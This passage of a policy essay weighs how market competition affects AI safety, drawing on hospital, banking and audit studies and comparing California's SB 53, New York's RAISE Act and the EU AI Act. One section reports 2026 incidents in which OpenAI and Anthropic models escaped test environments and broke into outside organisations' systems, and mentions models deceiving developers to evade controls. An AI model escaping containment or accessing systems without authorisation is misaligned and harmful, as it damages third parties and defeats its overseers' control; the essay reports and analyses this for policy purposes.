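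The working-paper version, Propper, Burgess and Green (2000), covers about 200 hospitals, where an average of 19% of these patients died in hospital within 30 days. Death rates were higher where competition was stronger. A hospital facing more competition than three quarters of the others had a death rate about 0.9 percentage points higher than one facing less competition than three quarters of them.

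The effect is small, and the adjustments may not remove all the differences between patients. Hospitals with many rivals are mostly in cities, where patients tend to be poorer and sicker. *Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2003), a later study, avoids part of this problem by following hospitals over time as government policy changed. The government promoted competition until 1995, played it down in 1996 and 1997, and then discouraged it. The study again found that competition was associated with worse results.

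Carol Propper later said in a statement published by Medical Xpress (2010) that hospitals "competed vigorously on waiting times" and neglected aspects of quality that are harder to measure. AI providers are in a similar position, because customers can see release dates, prices and benchmark scores much more easily than safety.

In 2006, the government brought competition back with different rules. Hospitals earned money only by attracting patients, and they could no longer do that by being cheaper because the government set a fixed price for almost every treatment. Family doctors had to offer patients a choice of five hospitals, and the government published more information about waiting times and, from 2007, quality.

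Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2013), in *Death by Market Power*, compared changes after the reform at hospitals that faced more competition with changes at hospitals that faced less. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any fixed difference between city and country hospitals. The figures here come from Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper's 2010 working paper, which used data on 162 hospitals from 2003 and 2007.

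They measured competition with the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of the hospitals' market shares. Four equal hospitals score 0.25 and five score 0.20, so a lower score means more competition. After the reform, a 10% lower score was associated with 2.46% fewer heart attack deaths, or about a third of a percentage point at the average death rate of 13.2%. By the same estimate, a market with five equal hospitals instead of four would have about 5% fewer such deaths.

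| | 1990s | From 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | Buyers and hospitals negotiated them | The government fixed them |
| Who chose the hospital | Health authorities and some family doctors | Patients, from at least five hospitals |
| Public information on quality | Almost none | Some |
| How researchers measured the effect | Comparison between hospitals, then over time | Comparison of changes before and after the reform |
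| Heart attack deaths where competition was stronger | Slightly higher | Lower |

Several other findings support the explanation that hospitals competed on quality. Before the reform, death rates were higher in areas with more competition, and afterwards they were lower. Better hospitals gained more patients than worse ones, and patients travelled further to reach them. Overall deaths in hospital also fell more where competition was stronger, though by much less than heart attack deaths. Gaynor and colleagues found shorter stays and no increase in spending.

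The result is open to dispute. Without the adjustments for patients, staff and area, the estimated effect on heart attack deaths in hospital is less than half as large and no longer statistically significant. The reform had no detectable effect on waiting times or on infections with MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics. Someone having a heart attack doesn't compare hospitals, so any benefit must have come indirectly, for example through managers who improved the whole hospital to attract patients for planned treatment.

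Bevan and Skellern (2011), in *Does competition between hospitals improve clinical quality?*, reviewed the evidence from both periods and questioned whether it supported the government's plans. Evidence from the United States is also mixed. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, also pays fixed prices. Most studies of its heart attack patients found lower death rates where hospitals faced more competition, but a study of Los Angeles found the opposite.

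The comparison also can't show that fixed prices caused the improvement. The 2006 reform changed prices, patient choice and information at the same time, and some hospitals gained more control over their finances in the same years. Fixed prices do have a special role in economic theory, because they leave quality as the main thing hospitals can compete on. If the price is higher than the cost of treating one more patient, a hospital gains from attracting patients and so has a reason to improve quality. A price below that cost would have the opposite effect.

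The hospital evidence supports a general principle for AI better than it supports any particular rule. Competition raised quality when the rules stopped hospitals from winning business by cutting costs where buyers couldn't see. A safety floor is meant to limit such cuts directly.

Competition among hospitals differs a lot from competition among AI providers, though. One public system paid for nearly all the care and could set every price, which no government does for AI models. Researchers can measure hospital death rates, but the worst AI accidents haven't happened. Patients bear the harm from a bad hospital, so their choices push hospitals towards safety. Customers of a dangerous AI model may have no reason to leave it if the harm falls on other people.

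### Banks and what they have to lose

Banking is a closer parallel for harm to outsiders, because a bank failure can cost depositors, taxpayers and other banks a great deal. Economists have disagreed for decades about whether competition makes such failures more likely.

Michael Keeley's *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990) argued that competition leads banks to take more risk. A bank with little competition can expect years of good profits, which it would lose if it failed. Competition reduces those future profits, so the bank has less to lose. Deposit insurance makes this worse, because insured depositors don't demand higher interest from a risky bank. Keeley found that large US banks with more market power held more capital (the owners' own money in the bank) and paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that depositors thought these banks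 were safer.

John Boyd and Gianni De Nicolò (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, pointed out that this argument leaves out borrowers. A bank with little competition charges more for loans. Businesses that owe more interest are more likely to go bankrupt, and they may take bigger risks to pay it back. Competition makes loans cheaper, which makes borrowers, and therefore banks, safer. David Martinez-Miera and Rafael Repullo (2010) added that cheaper loans also leave a bank with less income to cover its losses. In their model, bank failures can first become rarer and then more common as competition increases.

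Capital rules address Keeley's problem by making owners risk more of their own money. Suppose a gamble has a 50% chance of earning a bank an extra 30 and a 50% chance of ruining it. Insurance repays the depositors if the bank fails, so the owners lose only the bank's future profits and their capital. They will gamble if these total less than 30. With future profits worth 40 and capital of 5, they won't gamble. If competition cuts future profits to 20, the total falls to 25 and they will. A rule that raises capital to 15 brings the total to 35, so the owners no longer gain by gambling.

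The rule can also encourage the gambling it is meant to prevent. Thomas Hellmann, Kevin Murdock and Joseph Stiglitz (2000) noted that capital is expensive, so requiring more of it reduces a bank's future profits. If those profits fell from 20 to 12 in the example, the total would be only 27 and the owners would gamble again. Capital rules still help in many cases, but a regulator has to consider how they affect the value of staying in business.

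Keeley's argument applies fairly directly to AI. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues similarly found that AI firms care less about safety when they expect to gain little from a crowded race. The argument about borrowers has no clear equivalent, because paying more for an AI model doesn't usually make a company more dangerous. The banking evidence is therefore less reassuring for AI than for banks.

The nearest AI equivalent of a capital rule would require every provider to hold money or insurance against the harm its models might do. Like a bank's capital, the amount would be easy to check, which is an advantage over rules on safety work. But while a regulator can use a bank's past loans to estimate how much it might lose, AI providers have no such record for their most serious risks.

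## What makes a provider accountable

A regulator can find out whether a company holds enough money by looking at its accounts. It is much harder to find out whether a company tested a model properly, and a provider that expects nobody to look has little reason to give up the sales it could win by hurrying. For a safety rule to make every provider accountable, five links have to hold:

- The rule covers the provider.
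- The provider owes a duty clear enough for others to recognise a breach.
- The provider discloses what outsiders need to judge whether it met the duty.
- Somebody independent checks.
- A breach costs the provider more than it gained.

A heavy fine has little effect on a company that nobody inspects. Even a good inspector will have little to report if the company was allowed to set its own duty and chose a weak one.

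### Three laws

The European Union's AI Act covers every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Its strictest requirements apply to models that could cause harm on a large scale, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents*, Article 55 requires providers of these models to assess and reduce the risks, document their safety tests and report serious incidents. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to comply. Signing it is optional, but a company that doesn't sign has to show its compliance in some other way. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

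California's law (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, ten times the EU threshold. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same thresholds. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed a rewritten version the following March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate has published the amended text, which closely follows California's law.

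| | EU AI Act, most capable models | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Providers of models above 10²⁵ operations on the EU market | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those above $500 million in revenue | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
| Duty | Assess and reduce large-scale risks, and keep the model secure | Write, publish and follow a safety framework | The same |
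| Disclosure | Technical documents for regulators and reports of serious incidents | A report with each new model, and critical incidents within 15 days | The same, but critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Who checks | The Commission's AI Office, which can demand documents and test models | Nobody routinely, though the state reviews incident reports | An office in the Department of Financial Services reviews reports |
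| Penalty | Up to 3% of yearly global sales or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Status in December 2026 | Commission can enforce it since 2 August 2026 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

### A duty the company writes itself

The state laws require a large developer to follow its own safety framework, which lets the state enforce what was a voluntary policy. The framework has to cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, how it uses outside evaluators and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The laws don't set a minimum level of safety, so a framework with weak commitments on all ten topics would still satisfy SB 53.

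This gives a company a reason to promise little, since a vague promise is hard to break. A company can also drop a promise, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic removed its promise to pause, and it didn't prevent the removal.

Under SB 53, California's attorney general could ask a court to settle a dispute about what a framework means, but only after the model is released. One such dispute is over whether OpenAI owed a report on misalignment safeguards when it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

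SB 53 is stricter than some companies' own rules in one respect. OpenAI and Google DeepMind consider what rivals' models already make possible when they judge how dangerous their own are. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out information that people can easily get elsewhere, but only if the source isn't a general-purpose AI model, which the law calls a "foundation model". So a provider can't point to a rival's equally dangerous model to argue that its own creates no catastrophic risk, although it can still choose its own safeguards.

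The AI Act goes further by requiring providers to assess and reduce the risks regardless of their own policies. Even so, the code of practice lets each company propose its own criteria for acceptable risk, which the Commission can then challenge.

### Providers that fall outside

Under the state laws, a developer that has trained a model above the computing threshold but earns less than $500 million still has to report critical incidents, avoid misleading statements and publish basic facts about each new model. However, both states can fine only large developers, so smaller ones face no fine for ignoring these duties. This limits costs for smaller companies, but it also means that a small company with a dangerous model risks less by breaking the rules.

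A developer that stays below 10²⁶ operations falls outside both state laws, no matter how capable its model is. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that such models may one day pose catastrophic risks. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions.

None of the three laws exempts foreign companies. The AI Act requires a provider based outside the EU to appoint a representative there, and the RAISE Act covers any model that operates even partly in New York. Enforcement is harder, because a US state can sue a company in Beijing but may have trouble collecting a fine if the company has no American office or assets.

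Open-weight models aren't exempt either. The AI Act excuses providers of freely licensed models from some paperwork, but not if the models are in the most capable group. The larger gap is that someone who downloads an open-weight model and removes its safeguards uses far less than 10²⁶ operations, so the state laws don't treat that person as a frontier developer. The original developer may have followed its framework fully, and nobody can recall the copies.

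Such gaps also affect the providers that the rules cover. In the worked example with a floor on firm A alone, A earned 10 and B earned 70. A provider whose close rival is beyond a regulator's reach is in A's position, at least where the rule requires something costly. Most of the duties in SB 53 cost little to meet, so the disadvantage is probably small for now, but it would grow if the duties became more demanding.

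### Federal law and the states

As of late 2026, no federal law appears to have replaced the state laws, but the Trump administration wants to limit them. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the president signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that directs federal agencies to challenge state laws that interfere with a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order can't cancel a state law by itself, which would take an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling.

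SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. The contract exception could matter if a military customer wanted a company to do something the company's framework rules out. California can also accept a federal rule on incident reporting in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict.

### How large the fine has to be

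In the worked example, a firm gains 20 by going fast, whatever its rival does. It will obey a rule against going fast only if the fine, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, is more than 20.

If the regulator catches every breach, any fine above 20 is enough. If it catches a quarter of them, the fine has to exceed 80, which is a fast firm's total sales when its rival is careful. If it catches one in twenty, the fine has to exceed 400, which is four times the size of the market and more than any firm in the example could pay. Past a certain point, raising the fine does nothing, and the regulator has to get better at catching breaches.

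The maximum fines in the three laws are low by this measure. For a company with $500 million in yearly revenue, California's $1 million maximum is 0.2% of sales. The EU's 3% maximum is much higher, but in the example it would be 2.4 on sales of 80, about an eighth of what the firm gained, even if the regulator caught every breach.

Both states also reduced their fines before the laws took effect. California made a late change to SB 53 that cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to a State Assembly analysis. New York originally set limits of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, then lowered them to about California's level, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

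These comparisons make the laws look weaker than they are, for two reasons. First, none of the laws forbids developing and releasing models quickly, so a state fine has to outweigh only what a company gains by breaking its own framework or hiding an incident. That gain may be much less than the value of a lead over its rivals. A $1 million fine is too small mainly when the breach lets a company release a model weeks earlier. Second, companies also face consequences besides fines. A breach can bring lawsuits and drive customers away, and the Commission can restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn.

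Withdrawal is the strongest of these penalties. In the example, it would cost a fast firm up to 80 in sales, so a chance of withdrawal above 25% would deter the firm when its rival is careful. But a regulator may hesitate to withdraw a model that thousands of businesses depend on, and a provider that knows this will take the threat less seriously.

### Auditors who need customers

A provider's chance of being caught breaking a rule depends on who checks. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that SB 53 has "no systematic way to verify compliance". Its *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicts that enforcement will rely on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 protects employees who manage the most serious risks if they report a danger, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous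 way to do so. Legislators removed contractors from this protection and dropped a requirement for outside audits. According to a California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft, the audits would have started in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow.

The White House Accord calls for outside auditors, but only as a voluntary promise, and each company hires its own. Evidence from other industries suggests that letting companies hire their own auditors can defeat the purpose of an audit.

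*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required heavily polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. For two years, the researchers changed the rules for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. They randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated the measurements at some plants, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

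Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit. The plants also reduced their pollution, which suggests that they had expected the old audits to protect them.

If only 7 of every 59 violations reach the regulator, the chance of getting caught is about 12%, so the fine in the worked example has to exceed roughly 170. Cutting false passes by 80% would raise that chance to about 82%, and a fine of 25 would then be enough.

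The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each one contributed. AI audits would also be harder to fix this way, because a technician can remeasure a chimney's emissions, but nobody has an equally settled way to measure whether a model is safe.

Competition among auditors may make them more lenient. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 private testing stations in New York State. Stations with more competitors nearby passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed. The study was not an experiment, but the lost customers help explain the leniency, because a driver who expects to fail can go to another station.

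The state limited what the testing stations could charge, much as the English government fixed the prices that hospitals received, so both had to compete on something other than price. Hospitals with more competitors appear to have improved because patients want good treatment, while testing stations became more lenient because drivers want to pass. An AI provider that hires a safety auditor also wants to pass, especially if it is trying to release a model before a rival does.

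The remedy in Gujarat was to stop companies from choosing and paying their own auditors. New York has set up part of this arrangement, since large developers will share the cost of the office that administers the RAISE Act. A similar fund could pay auditors assigned by the office, but the Act doesn't require audits.

### An outside evaluator inside Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, doesn't accept payment from the companies it assesses, but it depends on them for access. Its 2026 work at Anthropic is a useful test of how much an independent checker can learn and how much of that the public gets to see.

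Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks from August to October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it thought 1.3 or 3 times as fast was also possible. It guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the speed-up.

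Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could say that evidence had been cut and describe it in general terms, but readers can't check the report's main estimate.

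Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but said the evidence was commercially sensitive and that publishing it "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". The reason is plausible, but it also means that competition weakens disclosure, because a company with closer rivals can lose more by publishing what outsiders need to judge it. SB 53 likewise lets developers remove trade secrets from the documents they publish, though they have to explain the cuts and keep the full version for five years.

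A regulator could see the evidence without publishing it, which would avoid most of this problem. METR's reviews show why someone outside the company should see it. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a small survey of how employees used its models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the next report, from August. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also found that the report's public version "overall understates" how much development was speeding up, as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development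 amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

METR could publish these criticisms, but it could not make Anthropic act on them. The criticisms would not easily lead to a penalty under the state laws either. SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. Experts can honestly disagree about how fast development is speeding up.

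Anthropic also controlled what METR examined. Partway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and improving its models' capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion on this. Several of the rules that Gan compared, including a safety floor, work only if a regulator can see this division. METR pointed out that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions. A law that guaranteed access would remove that worry.

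The small pool of qualified people also creates conflicts of interest. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that connection reviewed this person's work. California is drawing on the same pool. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, advises the state on how to put SB 53 into practice. Since working on the report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

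Singer and colleagues defend the basic design of SB 53. Companies have most of the expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. This should produce evidence for better laws later, without fixing rules too early in a field that changes quickly. But they think California needs to build more capacity to evaluate models, make sure it hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Their case depends on the state verifying companies' claims, and SB 53 does little to require this.

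### When agents got out of their tests

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic later disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during tests and broken into the systems of three organisations. KultureGeek reports that an outside testing company had set up the environment for Anthropic's tests incorrectly. These incidents tested the new laws sooner than legislators had expected.

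SB 53 clearly covers large developers like these two, and it requires their frameworks to address the risk that a model gets around oversight inside the company. But the break-ins didn't count as incidents the companies had to report. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, considers this a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

The gap comes from how SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident". A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and so does an incident in which somebody steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's trained parameters. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage. The last category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls,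 but only where this materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Break-ins that hurt nobody don't clearly fit any of these categories. Late changes to the bill had narrowed some of them to incidents that cause harm.

The RAISE Act uses the same definition, so its 72-hour deadline wouldn't have helped even if the law had been in force. But New York's new office can add reporting requirements without going back to the legislature, so it could close this gap quickly.

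Other laws still applied. On 30 September, the day after the White House Accord, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a subpoena to OpenAI as part of a wider inquiry into the incidents. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* quotes him saying that AI companies have a legal responsibility to prevent cyberattacks "during model testing and development" as well as after release. OpenAI said it had strengthened its safeguards, notified the organisations affected and published its findings. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two further bills on AI safeguards and ordered research into a "kill switch" for AI agents that escape human control.

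In August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It had also paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face break-in, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. But the Axios article also quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator, who pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. A company that supports a wider duty but opposes independent checks accepts the easier part of accountability.

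Public disclosure was also voluntary. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that the company had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents and that it should have one. The EU's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). In October it asked both companies how many incidents there were, whether any affected European organisations and how the companies had changed their risk assessments since. Their replies arrived on 24 November.

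Whether the AI Act covers the incidents is disputed. It exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers conclude that it doesn't apply to a model still being tested. A Commission official told reporters that the Act doesn't apply during testing, but does once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. The wording of Article 55 also supports the Commission, since it refers to risks from developing a model as well as from selling or using it. The incidents could therefore count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, according to people familiar with the case cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*.

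The same people told Bloomberg that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings as early as December 2026, though the decision could slip to January 2027. The Commission hasn't confirmed this. A spokesperson said in a statement that it had so far "only sent requests for information" (also quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). No regulator had fined either company by early December.

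The outcome matters for competition as well as for these two companies. If providers' legal duties begin only when they put a model on sale, they will compete under the fewest rules in their work on unreleased models, which rivals and regulators find hardest to see.

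## When safety rules or agreements protect the leading firms

Mandatory audits and wider reporting duties would make providers more accountable. They would also cost money, which large providers can afford more easily than small ones. An agreement among the leading firms to slow down raises a similar problem, because it would limit competition between them whether or not it made AI safer.

### Fixed costs and small providers

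Suppose a law requires every provider to hire an auditor, and the lawyers and engineers to deal with it, at a cost of $5 million a year. That is 0.01% of revenue for a provider with sales of $50 billion, and 10% for one with sales of $50 million. If the smaller provider had a profit margin of 8% before the law, it now makes a loss. It could raise its prices, but its large rival would not need to raise its own.

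A cost of this size matters less to a company trying to reach the frontier, which already has to pay for training. It would have added only about 4% to the estimated $130 million computing cost of training Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. The firms most at risk are those with modest costs, such as a specialist that adapts someone else's model for dentists.

More thorough oversight could be expensive even for the leading firms. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That is $200 million a year, four times the smaller provider's revenue.

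A mandatory wait before release is also harder on small firms than on large ones. If a company has one product and enough cash for a year, a 90-day wait uses up about a quarter of its remaining time. A large provider can keep selling its older models while it waits.

### What happened after Europe's privacy law

Some of the best evidence on how compliance costs change a technology market comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. It limits what both small and large firms may do with people's personal data.

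In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) tracked the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 leading websites used for jobs such as placing adverts and counting visitors. In the week after the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect, sites used 15% fewer suppliers for EU visitors. They were more likely to keep the large ones, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%, mostly because companies owned by Google and Facebook gained share.

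A website owner can't easily check how a supplier treats data, so a well-known supplier may seem legally safer. Businesses that buy AI could also favor well-known providers if a law made them responsible for the models they use.

By the end of 2018 the shift had disappeared from the market as a whole, though it persisted among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely. Websites may have overreacted at first, or they may have relaxed once they saw little enforcement. If they relaxed, the law stopped favouring big suppliers only because it no longer had much effect on what websites did.

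The effect on phone apps looks larger. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps, and that the number of new ones fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of how people choose apps and how developers decide whether to launch them, they estimate that the law reduces both app use and the benefit to users by about a third in the long run. The loss is so large partly because nobody can predict which apps will succeed, so halving the number of new apps also removes some that would have become popular.

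That estimate leaves out the value of better privacy. Google was also removing apps for breaking its own rules in those years, which makes it harder to say how many disappeared because of the law.

Frontier safety laws should do much less of this kind of damage, because the laws in California and New York apply only to companies that train very large models. The privacy rules also covered amateurs, whose apps might earn a few hundred dollars a year, so almost any legal work was enough to end them. The privacy studies mainly show the danger of rules that make no allowance for a company's size.

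### Scrutiny that helps newcomers

Safety demands can also make it easier for new companies to enter the market. In *Safety vs. Performance*, Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024) note that a well-known provider has more reputation to lose than a new company if its AI model behaves badly, so it has to meet a stricter safety standard. In their theoretical model, meeting that standard lowers performance, because training for safety pulls the AI model away from what customers would otherwise want.

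Suppose a model's error rate halves whenever its developer uses four times as much data. An established provider with a million examples gets 1% of answers wrong. If meeting the safety standard raises that to 2%, a newcomer that doesn't have to meet it can match the established provider with 250,000 examples. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that a newcomer can need far less data than the established provider has.

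Their proof concerns linear regression, a much simpler method than those behind language models, and it holds only if safety and performance conflict. Where customers pay for safety, as in Tsoy's travel agencies, the conflict is weaker and so is the newcomer's advantage. That advantage also comes from being allowed to be less safe. A law that puts heavier duties on the biggest providers would help newcomers in the same way, but it would also send more users to models that meet a lower standard.

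### The charge of regulatory capture

George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) argued that an industry usually obtains the regulation that governs it and shapes it for its own benefit. If a rule raises five firms' profits by $100 million each and costs 300 million people $3 each, the public loses $900 million and the firms gain only $500 million. But each firm has good reason to hire lobbyists, while hardly anyone will write to a legislator about $3. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated US airlines and in 40 years never approved a new major carrier.

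Max von Thun, Europe director of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, thinks the same thing could happen in AI. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, he said that many of the companies' views on safety are "very genuinely held". But he pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic spend enormous sums, have few lasting advantages over cheaper rivals and are seeking money from public investors. He said governments shouldn't let the companies "basically form a safety cartel". He would rather see public obligations like those in the EU's AI Act, along with competition rules that stop providers from locking customers in.

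In the same article, Kristy Loke, who researches AI governance at King's College London, also questioned the timing. Leading American companies called for slower development just as Chinese open-weight models were undercutting them on price. Like von Thun, she thinks the companies have both safety and commercial concerns.

In a post that appears in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), President Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into bankruptcy. Stigler would answer that the leaders expect the rules to help them.

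A provider may also want a common rule because it ends a race that hurts everybody. In the worked example, both firms earned more when a rule made them both careful. Lobbying for a rule therefore doesn't show whether a provider wants to end such a race or protect itself from competitors.

The details of what a company asks for are better evidence of its motives. Townhall objected that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for audits in his September 2026 essay on slowing down but never mentioned product liability. Audits are a fixed cost that large firms can bear more easily, whereas liability grows with the harm a product does, so the omission seemed to serve Anthropic's interests. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's next essay, which says that regulation should not weaken existing liability and that complying with it should not protect companies from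 lawsuits. That position is hard to reconcile with a plan to use regulation as a shield, though it doesn't commit Anthropic to anything until someone writes the bill.

A weak federal law that cancelled several stronger state laws would also benefit the large developers those state laws cover. The main House proposal, the FRONTIER Act, is part of a package that would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal ones, according to its sponsors' account in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other campaign groups asked Congress to let states go further and to have the government, rather than the companies, set the standards. Amodei also wants a federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed.

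Who evaluates the companies remains a concern. Townhall quotes David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, calling the evaluator METR "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". METR takes no money from the companies it assesses, but the people who fund and staff AI safety groups overlap with those around Anthropic. A law requiring a public body to choose the evaluator would address this criticism better than any assurance from Anthropic or METR.

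### Thresholds and the gaps below them

Rules usually protect small firms with a threshold. Most of California's duties, for example, apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The FRONTIER Act would instead vary its duties according to what a company does. Companies that train frontier models would have to publish safety plans, report incidents and submit to outside review, while those that only use other companies' tools would have the lightest requirements. A company's revenue and resources would also affect the audits it faced.

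A sharp threshold gives a firm just below it a reason to stay there. If the threshold is $500 million in revenue and the duty costs $5 million, crossing it costs 1% of revenue, and few companies would give up growth to avoid that. If the duty cost $50 million, or 10% of revenue, a firm might hold back sales or move part of its business to a partner. California counts affiliates' revenue, so a firm can't stay below the threshold simply by moving business to an affiliate.

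The more serious gap is that a provider's revenue doesn't determine how dangerous its models are. A company with 40 employees can release a model that helps people plan cyberattacks, and attackers will seek out the weakest safeguards. Exempting small providers therefore protects competition where it does the most harm. A threshold based on what a model can do reflects the danger better, but somebody has to test a model to know whether it meets the threshold, and testing is one of the costs that the threshold was meant to spare small firms.

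One way around this is to have every provider pay a share of its revenue, say 0.1%, into a fund that hires the auditors. A provider with $50 billion in sales would pay $50 million and one with $50 million would pay $50,000, but both could have the same audit if their models were equally dangerous. The fund would also stop companies from choosing their own auditors, as the experiment with Gujarat's factories did. Large providers would object, correctly, that they were paying for their rivals' audits, but those audits would also keep careless rivals from undercutting them.

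Townhall warns that an approval process based on model size would shut out startups. That depends on the size threshold. A startup with a model below the threshold would need no approval, so the process would burden newcomers who try to build models as large as the leaders'. These newcomers are few, but they are the most able to threaten the leaders' position.

### Why antitrust law distrusts a joint slowdown

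Providers might reach a common standard faster by agreeing on one themselves, but US law makes that risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some kinds, such as price-fixing, as illegal "per se", so firms can't defend them by showing that they did some good. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

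Courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to produce less. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat an agreement to slow AI development the same way, since rivals would be promising to deliver less or later.

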